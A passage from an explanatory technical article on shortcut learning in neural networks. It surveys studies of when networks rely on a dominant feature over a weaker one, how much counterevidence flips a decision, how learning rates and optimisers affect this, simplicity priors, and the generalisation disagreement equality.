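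A feature with a small share still affected the network's output. The researchers took the average difference in activations between inputs with and without a feature and added it to the network's activations. This flipped the output for that feature on every input and did not change the output for the other feature unless the addition was extremely large. The hard feature required a smaller addition than the easy one.

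A probe trained on the hard feature can detect it even when it accounts for only 5% of the variance, but a summary that keeps only the directions with the most variance may lose it. In one of the networks, the easy feature could be decoded perfectly from the top two directions, while decoding the hard feature from them was no better than chance.

The other problem arises when the features are correlated in the probe's own training data. For features with two equally common values, the variance explained is proportional to the squared length of the activation difference, the same quantity that determined the probe ranking in the Redwood study. Suppose the easy feature explains ten times as much variance as the hard one, their directions are perpendicular, and a simple probe learns from examples in which they always agree. When the features conflict, the probe's score is (10 − 1)/(10 + 1),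 or 82%, of its usual size, so the probe follows the easy feature and appears to detect only that one, even if the network computes both perfectly.

Lampinen and colleagues observed this bias when they trained new classifiers on their networks' activations. When two features were equally predictive, the classifiers used both about equally at low predictivity and relied increasingly on the easy one as predictivity rose. Easy features do not always have the largest share, however. In ResNets trained to report colour, shape and texture, shape had the largest share, although the networks learned colour first.

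### A feature that is partly missing

Du (2023), in *Neural Networks Are Implicit Decision Trees*, changed the MNIST-CIFAR test so that neither part of the image was redundant. Every training image combined a digit with a photograph, pairing 1 with cars or cats and 2 with trucks or dogs. The label was the object in the photograph, so the digit narrowed the choice to two classes and the photograph determined which of the two was correct.

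Du then tested a ResNet-18 on every combination. The network classified 99.7% of images with a 1 as "car" or "cat", whatever the photograph showed, and 99.0% of the dogs paired with a 1 as cats. Du compares this to a decision tree that branches first on the digit and then on the photograph. Only half the test images had a combination that occurred in training, so a network that always branched on the digit first could score at most 50%, and this one scored 49.2%. It still put 96.8% of the images in the right broad category, animal or vehicle.

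Gradient starvation would produce this pattern. Once the digit had narrowed the choice, the network still needed the photograph to distinguish an animal from a vehicle, but not a cat from a dog, because the digit already separated those two.

Retraining the last layer on all combinations raised accuracy to 68.1%, compared with 87.8% for a network trained on the photographs alone. Nearly all the remaining errors were within a category. Among images placed in the right category, the retrained network chose the right animal or vehicle about 70% of the time and the photograph network 89%, where guessing would give 50%. Relative to guessing, the last hidden layer supported about half the photograph network's ability to make this finer distinction. The original network had developed the ability only partly, and gave too little weight to what it had developed. The training data were artificial and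 contained no conflict cases, which is the setting most likely to leave a feature undeveloped.

### Late learning beside a shortcut

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) tracked when the weaker feature appears during training. In one of their datasets, the label depended on whether an odd or even number of ten bits were −1. A shortcut applied the same kind of rule to four other bits and agreed with the label in 90% of examples. At regular intervals, they measured the outputs of a small two-layer network and what a refitted last layer could decode.

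The network learned the shortcut first and the core feature much later. Simpler shortcuts delayed learning of the core feature more, though even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused some delay. With a steady supply of new examples, the network eventually learned the core feature completely, even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. The delay reduced accuracy when the dataset was limited.

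In their theory, the delay comes from the same shrinking gradient as in the XOR model. As in that model, the two features ended up in largely separate groups of neurons. When the correlation was strong, the shortcut's neurons kept their weights after the network had fully learned the core feature. Retraining the last layer worked mainly by shrinking the weights attached to those neurons.

Qiu and colleagues also give a formula that explains why the shortcut persists. If the core feature contributes c nats to the score, the shortcut contributes h, and λ is the share of conflict cases, the average loss is

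(1 − λ) · ln(1 + e^(−(c + h))) + λ · ln(1 + e^(−(c − h))).

For each value of c, some value of h minimises this loss. With 5% conflict cases, the results are:

| Core contribution c (nats) | Best shortcut contribution h | Margin on conflict cases | Margin with h set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | −2.94 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.17 | −1.17 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 3.51 | 5 |

At the start of training, the core feature is missing, so retraining can't recover it. When c reaches 1 nat, the feature is present and always favors the right label, but the network still gets every conflict case wrong. The core feature outweighs the other at about 1.8 nats. On balanced data, the best value of h is zero, so retraining corrects the conflict cases as soon as c is above zero. This fits the experiments, in which retraining helped most early in training. On this account, the core feature can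 be missing from a network at first and outweighed later.

### Conditions that favour each explanation

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch, varying both the minority share and the relative complexity of the features. They extended the MNIST-CIFAR test, keeping the handwritten 0 or 1 as the shortcut. The core feature was another digit, an item of clothing or, as in the original, a car or truck. When 1% or 5% of the training images were conflict cases, a refitted last layer could decode the core feature almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut.

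Without any conflict cases, the networks got every image in the worst group wrong. The second digit and the clothing were still decodable with high accuracy, so the shortcut had only outweighed them. For cars and trucks, the hardest pair, Du reports that retraining reached only 62% on the worst group, not far above chance. A feature is therefore most likely to be missing when it is much harder to learn than the shortcut and the network can classify the training data without it.

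*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* combines the two conditions in an inequality. A network learns the shortcut faster at first if

β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and α is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. At α = 0.95, the shortcut needs to be only 1.1 times as strong as the core feature, while at α = 0.6 it needs to be five times as strong. The derivation leaves strength without a strict definition, so nobody can simply read the threshold off a set of photographs.

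When the features are closer in complexity, the network may learn them together. Qiu and colleagues found this with rules whose simpler parts help the network learn the harder ones. Several correction methods look for conflict cases among the examples that a briefly trained network gets wrong, but they did not reliably find those cases in these data.

The effect of training time depends on the supply of conflict cases. A network that keeps seeing new ones still has a reason to learn the core feature, whereas it can memorise a small fixed set and stop learning from it. Izmailov and colleagues found that longer training on the benchmarks made little difference to what a new last layer could decode, but their networks started from pretrained weights.

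Pretraining made a much larger difference. A ResNet-50 with random starting weights gave poor results on Waterbirds and on satellite images even after its last layer was retrained, though on CelebA it came closer to the pretrained networks. A pretrained network often has the weaker feature before it is trained on data with the shortcut, so the feature is more likely to be outweighed than missing. But fine-tuning can still add to what pretraining supplied. On CelebA, the satellite images and the chest X-rays, it made the core feature easier to decode in every model tested.

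## How much contrary evidence flips a decision?

If a network has learned the weaker feature but gives it too little weight, enough contrary evidence should flip its decision. Researchers can either strengthen the feature in the text or image, or change the training so that the network gives it more weight.

### Strengthening the weaker feature

The Redwood researchers tried the first approach on the text contests in which two features had always agreed during training. They rewrote passages to make the losing feature more intense, which was possible for 33 of the 37 features. In one contest, the classifier had learned to separate emotional lies from unemotional true statements, and it classified by emotion rather than truth. A rewritten test passage claimed in a flat tone that clockwork engines installed under the Atlantic in 1812 cause the tides, and that the Mediterranean rises six kilometres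 every Tuesday. Every sentence was false, but the classifier still put the passage in the unemotional class by 5.6 nats, a probability of 0.996.

In probes, the rewriting moved the log-odds towards the losing feature by only 0.22 nats on average, while clear wins commonly had margins of 5 to 20 nats. It changed the winner in one of 663 contests. In fine-tuned models, the average shift was 3.7 nats over the 380 pairs that the researchers could grade, with 6.7 nats when the features were nearly tied and 2.2 nats when they were far apart. The rewriting flipped 58% of the near-ties but did not change the winner when the margin was 10 to 30 nats. Some of the flips may be due to chance, because retraining on unchanged data also sometimes reverses a near-tie.

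Adding more lies to a passage that is already false adds little independent evidence, just as weak signs in the office's post add little when they always occur together. A probe's margin depends on how far each feature shifts the average activation, so the tiny change suggests that a passage full of lies shifts the average barely more than an ordinary false passage does. The probe result fits the third view, in which the ranking is set before training. The fine-tuning result fits it less well, because if every feature had one fixed rating, intensifying a feature should shift close and one-sided contests by similar amounts.

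### How extractability affects the number of counterexamples

Counterexamples are training examples in which the two features conflict and the label matches the weaker one. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) studied how many counterexamples a model needs. They started from a puzzling error by BERT, an early pretrained language model. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT predicted that a lawyer following a judge implies the judge following the lawyer, apparently because the two sentences contain the same words.

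Of the training examples with such overlap, 90% had the label "implies" and the other 10% were counterexamples. The fine-tuned model did not use information about who did what to whom, even though probes could recover it from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy.

Lovering and colleagues proposed extractability as the explanation and measured it by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the inputs. The method divides the examples into successive blocks, most of them larger than the one before. A classifier trained on the earlier blocks predicts the labels in the next block, and the total cost is

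MDL = Σ −log₂ p(correct label | input, earlier blocks).

A confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to a feature's description length, while a 50/50 guess adds one bit. A feature the classifier learns from a few examples therefore has a short description length. Relative extractability is the shortcut's description length divided by the core feature's, so a value above 1 means the core feature is easier to extract. All the classifier's weights can change during this measurement, so it reflects both how quickly a model can learn a feature and what its activations already contain.

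They first tested the idea on a small recurrent network that read sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2, with a description length of about 0.4 kilobits. They paired it with four core features:

| Core feature | Description length (kilobits) | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|
| The number 1 is present | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 176 | 0.002 |
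| Two adjacent numbers are equal | 242 | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 398 | 0.001 |

Guessing all 200,000 labels would take 200 kilobits. The last two features took more because classifiers trained on the small early blocks made confident mistakes.

The training set also had 200,000 sequences. Initially, half contained both the core feature and the shortcut, and half contained neither. The researchers then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the sequences with counterexamples that contained only the shortcut. When the core feature was the presence of a 1, replacing 0.1% of the sequences, or 200, was enough to eliminate the errors. But when the core feature was that the first and last numbers were equal, the network did not rely on it alone even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

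Little of this resistance is warranted, because the core feature always predicts the label correctly. If a share r of the sequences are counterexamples, the presence of a 2 supports the positive label by ln((1 − r)/(2r)) nats, which is only 0.69 nats at r = 0.2 and zero at r = 1/3.

Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned language models to recognise grammatical English sentences, using 20 pairs of features and 2,000 initial training examples for each. In one pair, the core feature was subject-verb agreement, and the shortcut was a singular noun just before the verb. For every pair, they recorded the lowest counterexample rate at which the model classified the test sentences almost perfectly.

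This rate tended to be lower when the core feature was easier to extract relative to the shortcut, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core feature was the easier one to extract, T5 used it without any counterexamples. BERT and T5 could also learn every core feature when trained on it alone, so their failures did not come from an inability to represent it.

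These results support the third view. A separate measurement of the two features helps predict which one the fine-tuned model will use, although enough counterexamples can make it use the other. The researchers caution that they did not show that extractability causes the preference. Showing this would require changing extractability before fine-tuning.

### Number or fraction of counterexamples

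Lovering and colleagues kept the size of each training set fixed, so the number of counterexamples and their fraction rose together. The Redwood researchers separated the two and found that the number mattered rather than the fraction, in both fine-tuned models and probes.

This would be surprising if a network weighted the shortcut by how well it predicts the label, because the weight of evidence, ln((1 − λ)/λ), depends only on λ, the fraction of examples where the shortcut is wrong. The compression theory of Marty and colleagues explains it better. Correcting the shortcut's errors across N examples takes N · H(λ) bits, where H(λ) is the uncertainty per label. The correction takes 469 bits for 100 counterexamples in 1,000 examples, 808 bits for 100 in 10,000, and 4,690 bits for 1,000 in 10,000. Whether a more complex rule is worth learning therefore depends much more on the number of errors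 than on their fraction.

### Training on a third cell

Another experiment added one whole conflict cell to the training data. For example, if Spanish code is labeled X and English prose is labeled Y, adding Spanish prose labeled Y shows that language alone does not determine the label. The researchers then tested the classifier on the remaining cell, English code, which should be labeled X.

Across the 663 pairs, the third cell moved nearly every classifier towards the intended feature, typically by 10 to 20 nats. In 69% of cases, this was enough for the classifier to get the fourth cell right. The method failed systematically when the original difference in strength exceeded about 12.7 nats. This pattern is consistent with the third cell supplying a limited amount of evidence, enough to overcome small differences but not large ones. The failures mostly involved safety-related behaviours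 such as lying. When the competing feature was leetspeak, the third cell barely moved the classifier.

A classifier that gets the fourth cell, English code, wrong may be ignoring the weaker feature, or it may require both features. The three training cells don't rule out the second explanation, because a classifier that answers X only when a passage is both Spanish and code gets all of them right. The language-model experiments of Lovering and colleagues have the same limitation, because their sentences never contained the core feature without the shortcut.

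### Naming the intended feature

The Redwood researchers also tried telling the model which feature to use. For example, to teach it to classify passages by how much numerical detail they contain, they described that feature in the prompt and told the model to ignore every other property. They compared this with a neutral prompt of the same form.

With fine-tuning, naming a feature moved the model towards it in the large majority of 1,326 conditions. This usually happened even when the model had favoured a competing feature. Naming some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, moved the model away from them, perhaps because it already favoured them so strongly. In a model with 27 billion weights, naming worked even for lying.

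This fits the second view. The instruction adds no labelled examples, so its success suggests that the model could already compute the named feature and only had to be prompted to use it.

Naming the feature in the instruction had almost no effect on probes. The instruction came before the passage, so it could affect how the model processed every word, but the average activations barely changed. The probe's ranking therefore stayed close to the one set by pretraining.

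### Larger training steps

Training settings can also change which feature a network relies on, even with the same data. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They argue that networks learn the shortcut first at any learning rate. In their account, large steps make the network's output scores grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in its wrong answers on conflict cases, and these mistakes produce large corrections.

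Suppose that 2.5% of the training examples are conflict cases and that the network follows the shortcut, with a margin of +m on the other examples and −m on the conflict cases. With logistic loss, the conflict cases have the following influence:

| Margin m (nats) | Conflict cases' share of the loss | Their share of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% |
| 4 | 85% | 58% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 99% |

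Barsbey and colleagues proved the general form of this effect. When every score of a network that follows the shortcut is multiplied by k, the ratio of its loss on conflict cases to its loss on the rest grows roughly as k · e^(αk), where α is a positive constant. Conflict cases then make up a larger share of the total loss, even though the training set is the same.

The argument is compatible with the theory of gradient starvation, even though that theory attributes the problem to confidence. Confidence reduces the gradient only from examples that the shortcut classifies correctly. Without conflict cases, the shortcut makes no mistakes, so they can't produce the correction that a large learning rate is supposed to provide.

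The experiments used several image datasets with a known shortcut, including versions of Colored-MNIST and MNIST-CIFAR, as well as CelebA and Waterbirds. In most experiments, training continued until the network classified every training example correctly. Higher learning rates generally improved accuracy on test data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. On Colored-MNIST, the difference between the best and worst settings was about 4 percentage points for a fully connected network, 23 for ResNet-18 and 31 for ResNet-50. The gain would be smaller for anyone already using a reasonable learning rate, and very large rates made training unstable.

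The accuracy of a ResNet-18 correlated very strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from conflict cases during training. This supports the proposed mechanism but does not establish it, because a higher learning rate also changes many other aspects of training. Puli and colleagues suggest instead that large steps make margins more equal across examples. Barsbey and colleagues found evidence against this on two datasets, where a high learning rate widened the gap between the average losses on majority and conflict cases. The difference was small on Colored-MNIST and large on a dataset of paired digits.

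Larger steps also made the activations before the last layer respond more selectively to the core feature. The improvement therefore seems to involve both what the network learns and how its last layer weights it, which favours the first view. This finding also counts against a strict form of the third view, because the data, architecture and starting weights alone did not determine the outcome.

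### Removing misleading examples

Removing examples that encourage the shortcut is an alternative to adding counterexamples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* proposes a way to choose which examples to remove without knowing which images contain a conflict. The most misleading images have an easy shortcut and a difficult core feature, such as a barely recognisable waterbird on a lake.

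The method trains two networks. The first gives extra weight to the examples it already classifies best, so it relies increasingly on the shortcut. The second trains with the first network's log-probabilities added to its own scores, so it can reduce the loss mainly by learning what the first network missed. The first network's loss on an image, averaged over training, measures the difficulty of the shortcut, and the second network's average loss measures the difficulty of the core feature.

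The method keeps the images with a high shortcut loss, which should include most of the conflict cases. It fills the remaining places with other images, choosing them by their core-feature loss. An ordinary network then trains on the selected images. With only a tenth of the training data, accuracy on the worst group changed as follows:

| Benchmark | All training data | Random tenth | Selected tenth |
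|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 62.2% | 91.9% |
| Colored-MNIST | 56.6% | 1.8% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 66.0% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 51.1% | 84.3% |

MetaShift and UrbanCars-B are also image benchmarks with known shortcuts. Average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8% on Waterbirds and from 87.3% to 85.0% on MetaShift, but rose on the other two benchmarks.

The Waterbirds results show that the fraction of conflict cases can matter as well as their number. The full training set contains about 240 conflict cases, or 5%. A model trained on a random tenth of the set, with about 24 conflict cases (still 5%), is 19 points less accurate on the worst group than one trained on the full set. If the tenth is instead chosen to include all 240, they make up half of the training data, and worst-group accuracy is almost 11 points higher than with the full set.

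The Redwood result need not conflict with this. In those texts, the weaker feature predicted every label, so a model that used it gained little by also relying on the stronger one. Birds in photographs are harder to recognise reliably, so the best balance between the bird and the background depends on how common each combination of the two is, as in the linear theory of Lim and colleagues.

Much of the benefit may come from balancing the groups. A random tenth of the images, chosen using the group labels, reached 92.7% on Waterbirds and 84.0% on UrbanCars-B, about the same as the new method. It reached only 70.1% on MetaShift, so the choice of individual images seems to matter there. The Waterbirds score is close to what retraining only the last layer achieves, so the second view is enough to explain the result on that benchmark.

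### Changing the optimiser

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) compared optimisers on artificial tasks, using a network with one hidden layer. They studied three in detail: stochastic gradient descent with momentum; Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight; and Muon, which adjusts whole matrices of weights together.

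One task tested many weak features against one strong feature. The label was the majority vote of 17 independent signs, each observed with noise. A stronger cue matched the label in about 90% of training examples but only half of test examples. When the cue conflicted with the label, accuracy was 36% for networks trained with momentum, 38% with Adam and 25% with Muon. Reversing the cue changed 58% of the answers with Adam and 74% with Muon.

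Networks trained without the cue reached about 80% accuracy with each of the three optimisers, so the votes were learnable. But the training data justified some of the resistance, because evidence that is right 80% of the time on average is worth 1.39 nats, compared with 2.20 for a cue that is right 90% of the time. The experiment also doesn't show whether the cue stopped the network from learning the votes or only outweighed them, because the researchers trained networks without the cue instead of removing it from a trained network's inputs.

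A second task had no shortcut. Only 80 of its 3,124 inputs carried information about the label, and the hardest examples required the network to combine four hidden signs. Zhang and Liu tested 20 optimiser configurations, and all scored between 49.9% and 50.5% on these examples, where guessing gives 50%.

They then kept the weights from the 3,044 irrelevant inputs at their random starting values while training the rest of the network. The irrelevant inputs still affected the network, but it could no longer adapt to them. Accuracy on the hardest examples changed as follows:

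| Training and testing | Momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.2% | 50.4% | 49.9% |
| Irrelevant inputs removed only after training | 50.1% | 50.2% | 50.5% |
| Their weights frozen during training | 70.6% | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| Irrelevant inputs removed throughout | 83.1% | 79.7% | 72.8% |

In a limited training set, some irrelevant inputs match the labels by chance, and a network can use these matches to memorise examples. Freezing the weights restricts this, but it also reduces the trainable weights from about 800,000 to 21,000, and the researchers did not run a control that removed as many weights elsewhere. The method also requires knowing in advance which inputs are irrelevant.

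Removing those inputs after training did not help, which suggests that ordinary training had not produced a usable rule for the hardest examples. This resembles the first view, although the obstacle was memorised noise rather than a dominant feature. Zhang and Liu note that a different last layer might have recovered useful information, but they did not test this.

Freezing the weights from the background noise also removed Muon's apparent advantage over momentum and Adam in a third task. The relevant pair of inputs varied between examples, and the rarest pair mattered in only 10% of them. With ordinary training, Muon classified 67.6% of those examples correctly, compared with 55.6% for momentum and 56.0% for Adam. With the weights frozen, the scores rose to 84.4%, 84.9% and 88.6% respectively. The pair was equally rare in both cases, so its rarity alone could not explain the poor results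 of ordinary training.

Freezing or removing irrelevant inputs does not always help. In a fourth task, which combined shortcuts, noise and a weaker core signal, accuracy on the hardest examples stayed between 50.7% and 52.4% even with every input unrelated to the label removed.

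## When a strong default helps generalisation and when it harms it

Many remedies for shortcut reliance raise accuracy on the worst-performing group but lower average accuracy, because the dominant feature predicts the correct label for most inputs. Whether a strong default is worth keeping depends on the inputs the network receives after training.

### A prior over functions

A strong default may help large networks generalise. A network with more weights than training examples can fit almost any labelling, even a random one. Many functions fit the training examples but do badly on new ones, yet on real data the network usually learns one that does well. A group at Oxford that includes Ard Louis and Chris Mingard attributes this to a preference for simple functions that the network has before training.

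Their argument uses the parameter-function map, which assigns to each setting of the weights the function that the network then computes. Many settings compute the same function. If someone draws the weights at random, the probability of getting a function f is P(f), the network's prior over functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argued that this prior strongly favours simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, write the relationship as

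P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are constants and K(f) is the function's complexity. To measure complexity, they list the function's outputs for all inputs as a string of zeros and ones and calculate how well the string compresses.

They studied functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, and therefore 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) functions. They trained a small ten-layer network on 64 of the inputs and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance on the test inputs.

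The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a function picked at random is almost always complex. If the probability of each function falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and an untrained network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. Mingard and colleagues measured a nearly flat distribution of this kind.

They then weakened the preference for simple functions by drawing the starting weights from a wider range, which has this effect in networks with tanh activation. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this no longer offset the much larger number of complex functions. Both versions of the network fitted the training inputs perfectly, but the one with the weaker preference made many more test errors when the target function was simple. Both did poorly on very complex targets. Widening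 the range of starting weights also increased the test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

This is better evidence than the prior alone because it shows that generalisation gets worse as the preference weakens. It also shows that the benefit depends on the target. Averaged over every possible target function, the two networks and the random learner would do equally badly. A preference for simple functions helps because the labels people want to predict tend to follow simple rules.

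### From the prior to a trained network

Suppose we keep drawing random weights and discard every network that makes a mistake on the training set S. By Bayes' rule, each function that fits S then has the probability

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. The training data eliminate functions but do not change the odds between those that remain.

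A rule that is wrong on 5% of inputs has a 3.8% chance (0.95^64) of fitting 64 random examples, and less than a one in a hundred billion chance of fitting 500. Data can therefore overcome a strong preference for a simple rule that makes mistakes. But suppose a rule based on the background and a rule based on the bird both label every training image correctly, and the bird rule takes ten more bits to describe. If the prior fell exactly as 2^(−K), where K is the rule's description length in bits, the background rule would be 1,024 times as likely as the bird rule, and more images of the same kind would not change those odds.

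A single conflict case rules out the pure background rule. A background rule with a memorised exception still fits, but it takes longer to describe, so there is the same trade-off between length and errors as in the compression theory of Marty and colleagues.

Real training follows gradients instead of drawing weights at random. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the difference matters. For each task, the researchers typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different starting weights, stopped each one as soon as it made no training errors, and recorded its labels on the test set. They then compared the frequency of each set of labels with its probability under random sampling, which they estimated using an approximation for very wide networks.

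The two probabilities correlated closely for several architectures and optimisers, on data that included handwritten digits, images of clothing and film reviews. Under random sampling, the probabilities of different functions varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the trained networks nearly always computed functions from a small group that had high probability and low error. The researchers concluded that the prior explains most of the generalisation and that the optimiser has a secondary effect.

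Barsbey and colleagues changed only the learning rate and found that the secondary effect can still matter for a learned default. The Oxford theory mainly addresses why networks generalise at all, and the 2025 study explicitly separates this question from how to improve a network that already generalises.

In his thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) reports that training approximates Bayesian sampling in wide networks. He also examines how this approximation breaks down when networks learn new features, which is essential in tasks such as the XOR problem. He finds that a prior can favour its most probable functions so strongly that a network underfits many targets. A stronger preference for simplicity therefore doesn't always improve generalisation.

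### Why two networks disagree about as often as each errs

Trained networks with the same architecture can differ in their predictions, and how often they disagree can be used to estimate their error without labels. If two networks give different answers on 12% of new inputs, each tends to be wrong on about 12% of them. Nakkiran and Bansal reported this in 2020 for networks trained on separate datasets, according to *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021). Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021) that it also holds for two training runs on the same dataset. The relationship is now called the generalisation disagreement equality.

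Their explanation was that a large collection of runs is well calibrated. Suppose, for each image in some group, a share p of the runs answer "cat" and the rest answer "dog". Calibration means that a share p of these images are cats. A single run then mistakes a dog for a cat in p(1 − p) of the images and a cat for a dog in another p(1 − p), so its error rate is 2p(1 − p). Two runs also disagree on 2p(1 − p) of the images. With p = 0.7, both rates are 42%.

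Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when people most need the estimate. Checking the calibration on a new dataset also requires labels, which the method was meant to avoid.

In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2024) derive the equality from common and rare features, without assuming calibration. They trained 20 copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found the 50 directions that explained most of the activity in each network's last hidden layer. They counted directions that correlated strongly across networks as the same feature, which left 680 features.

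A few of these features occurred in many images, but most were rare. The more common a feature was, the more networks had learned it. Images that nearly all the networks classified correctly had few features and looked typical of their class. Images the networks disagreed on had more of the rare features and often showed an unusual object or viewpoint. Networks that shared many features tended to make the same mistakes.

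Their simplified model has two classes and two kinds of images, some with a few common features and others with a larger number of rare ones. Each network learns a limited number of features and is more likely to learn common ones. It classifies an image correctly if it has learned at least one of the image's features, and otherwise guesses.

In their standard example, 70% of images have five of their class's 20 common features, and the rest have ten of its 180 rare features. Each network learns seven common and three rare features per class. The probability that it has learned none of the five common features in an image is

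C(13, 5) / C(20, 5) = 0.083,

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. Half the guesses are wrong, so the error rate on these images is about 4%. For images with rare features, the probability of recognising nothing is 0.84 and the error rate is 42%.

The disagreement rate also depends on how two networks guess when neither recognises an image. Jiang and colleagues assume that networks with any learned feature in common then give the same answer 90% of the time. Their formulas give the following results:

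| Images | Share of data | Error of one network | Disagreement of two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With common features | 70% | 4% | 8% |
| With rare features | 30% | 42% | 21% |
| All | 100% | 16% | 12% |

On images with common features, two networks seldom fail together. Nearly every mistake by either one produces a disagreement, so they disagree about twice as often as each errs. On images with rare features, both usually fail and make the same guess, so they disagree only half as often as each errs. Over all images, these differences partly cancel, leaving a gap of about four points between the disagreement and error rates. Jiang and colleagues measured a similar gap on CIFAR-10, where average accuracy was 81% and agreement was 85%.

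The cancellation requires the right balance of common and rare features. Jiang and colleagues predicted that merging classes would preserve this balance, and the gap stayed at four or five points when they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five, three or two. They also predicted that changing the mix of images would disturb the balance. When they divided the images into five groups by how blue they were, the gap ranged from five to ten points. But agreement rates within these groups had standard deviations of 11 to 15 points, so the evidence for this second prediction is weak.

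The equality fails completely if all the networks share a learned default that is wrong. Two networks that both classify birds by the background agree on every waterbird on land, and both are wrong. Disagreement measures only the errors caused by features that some networks learn and others don't.

### Rare features under coarse and fine labels

Strong defaults can harm generalisation when an input lacks the common features, such as a close-up of a cat's fur that doesn't show the ears. In *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) prove that a network can fail on such images even after it has learned to classify ordinary ones almost perfectly, and that more detailed labels can prevent this.

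The artificial images consist of patches and belong to two classes, say cats and dogs, each with k breeds. Some patches contain a feature shared by the whole class, others contain a feature specific to the breed, and the rest are noise. The two kinds of features are equally strong and equally reliable. Easy images contain both kinds, while hard images contain only the breed's feature, along with faint traces of the other class's shared feature and a patch of strong noise.

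A two-layer convolutional network trained only on easy images at first responds about equally to features common to a whole class and features specific to one breed. With the coarse labels "cat" and "dog", every cat image contains the common cat feature, but if there are k breeds, only about one image in k contains a particular breed's feature. The weights for the common feature therefore grow about k times as fast. By the time the loss is small, the response to a breed's feature is about 1/k of the response to the common feature, or roughly 1% with 100 breeds.

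As patch length grows, the error on easy test images approaches zero, but the error on hard ones stays above a fixed level. This holds for any training time polynomial in the patch length. The result supports the first view, that dominant features keep a network from learning weaker ones. The untrained network responds equally to both kinds of features, so a pre-existing ranking cannot explain the outcome.

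Hong and colleagues then label the same images by breed. This raises the prevalence of each breed's own feature within its labelled class from 1/k to 1, so it appears as often as the common feature, and the network learns both at about the same speed. The network then classifies an image as a cat or a dog according to the highest-scoring breed. Its error approaches zero on both easy and hard images, provided the number of breeds isn't too large.

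*Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) calls learning only the common features a shortcut, because irrelevant patterns can cause errors when those features are faint. In both theories, the shortcut is a real property of the class, so a network's default can be harmful even without false correlations in the training data, because some inputs lack the feature it depends on.

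Experiments with photographs show that more detailed pretraining labels help, up to a point. Hong and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-34 on iNaturalist 2021, a collection of photographs of living things, and fine-tuned it to sort them into 11 broad groups. Pretraining on finer biological categories reduced the final error when there were fewer than about 1,000 categories. The error rose again with many more categories, and was very high when every photograph had its own label. Randomly assigned categories gave the worst results, so the additional labels have to correspond to real differences.

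These experiments measured the error over all photographs, not just those without common features. The results fit the theory but do not show that rare features caused the improvement. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that training only on easy images exaggerates the effect, although they expect real datasets to contain few hard images.

### The break-even point

Whether a network should follow its dominant feature depends on that feature's alignment, the share of evaluation inputs for which it indicates the correct label. A network that uses only this feature has an accuracy equal to the alignment. If the weaker feature alone gives 85% accuracy on any evaluation distribution, following the dominant feature is more accurate only when its alignment exceeds 85%. It is ten points better at 95% alignment and 35 points worse at 50%.

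Developers usually test a network on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training set but are not used in training. If the dominant feature matches the label in 95% of examples in both sets, a network that uses only that feature scores 95% on the held-out examples. It gets this score whether the feature will match the label 95% or 50% of the time after deployment. Comparing two such networks is even less informative, because they always make the same predictions.

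*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends suspicion when a simple system appears to solve a hard problem, even on held-out data. It proposes using a low-capacity network to detect whether a dataset contains a shortcut. This is compatible with the Oxford group's argument for simplicity. A preference for simple functions helps when the simplest function that fits the training data is also right for the evaluation data, but neither the preference nor the training data can guarantee that.

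### What a conflict set adds

A conflict set is a collection of labelled examples in which the dominant feature indicates the wrong label. If A is a network's accuracy when the dominant feature is right and C its accuracy on conflict cases, its overall accuracy at alignment a is

a · A + (1 − a) · C.

At 95% alignment, C accounts for only a twentieth of the result. At 50%, it accounts for half.

To see how much an ordinary score can hide, suppose the weaker feature is a measurement with a bell-shaped distribution in each class, and that it still gives 85% accuracy alone. An unusually high or low measurement can then outweigh the dominant feature, which is worth 2.94 nats at 95% alignment. If the two features are independent within each class, four possible networks have these accuracies:

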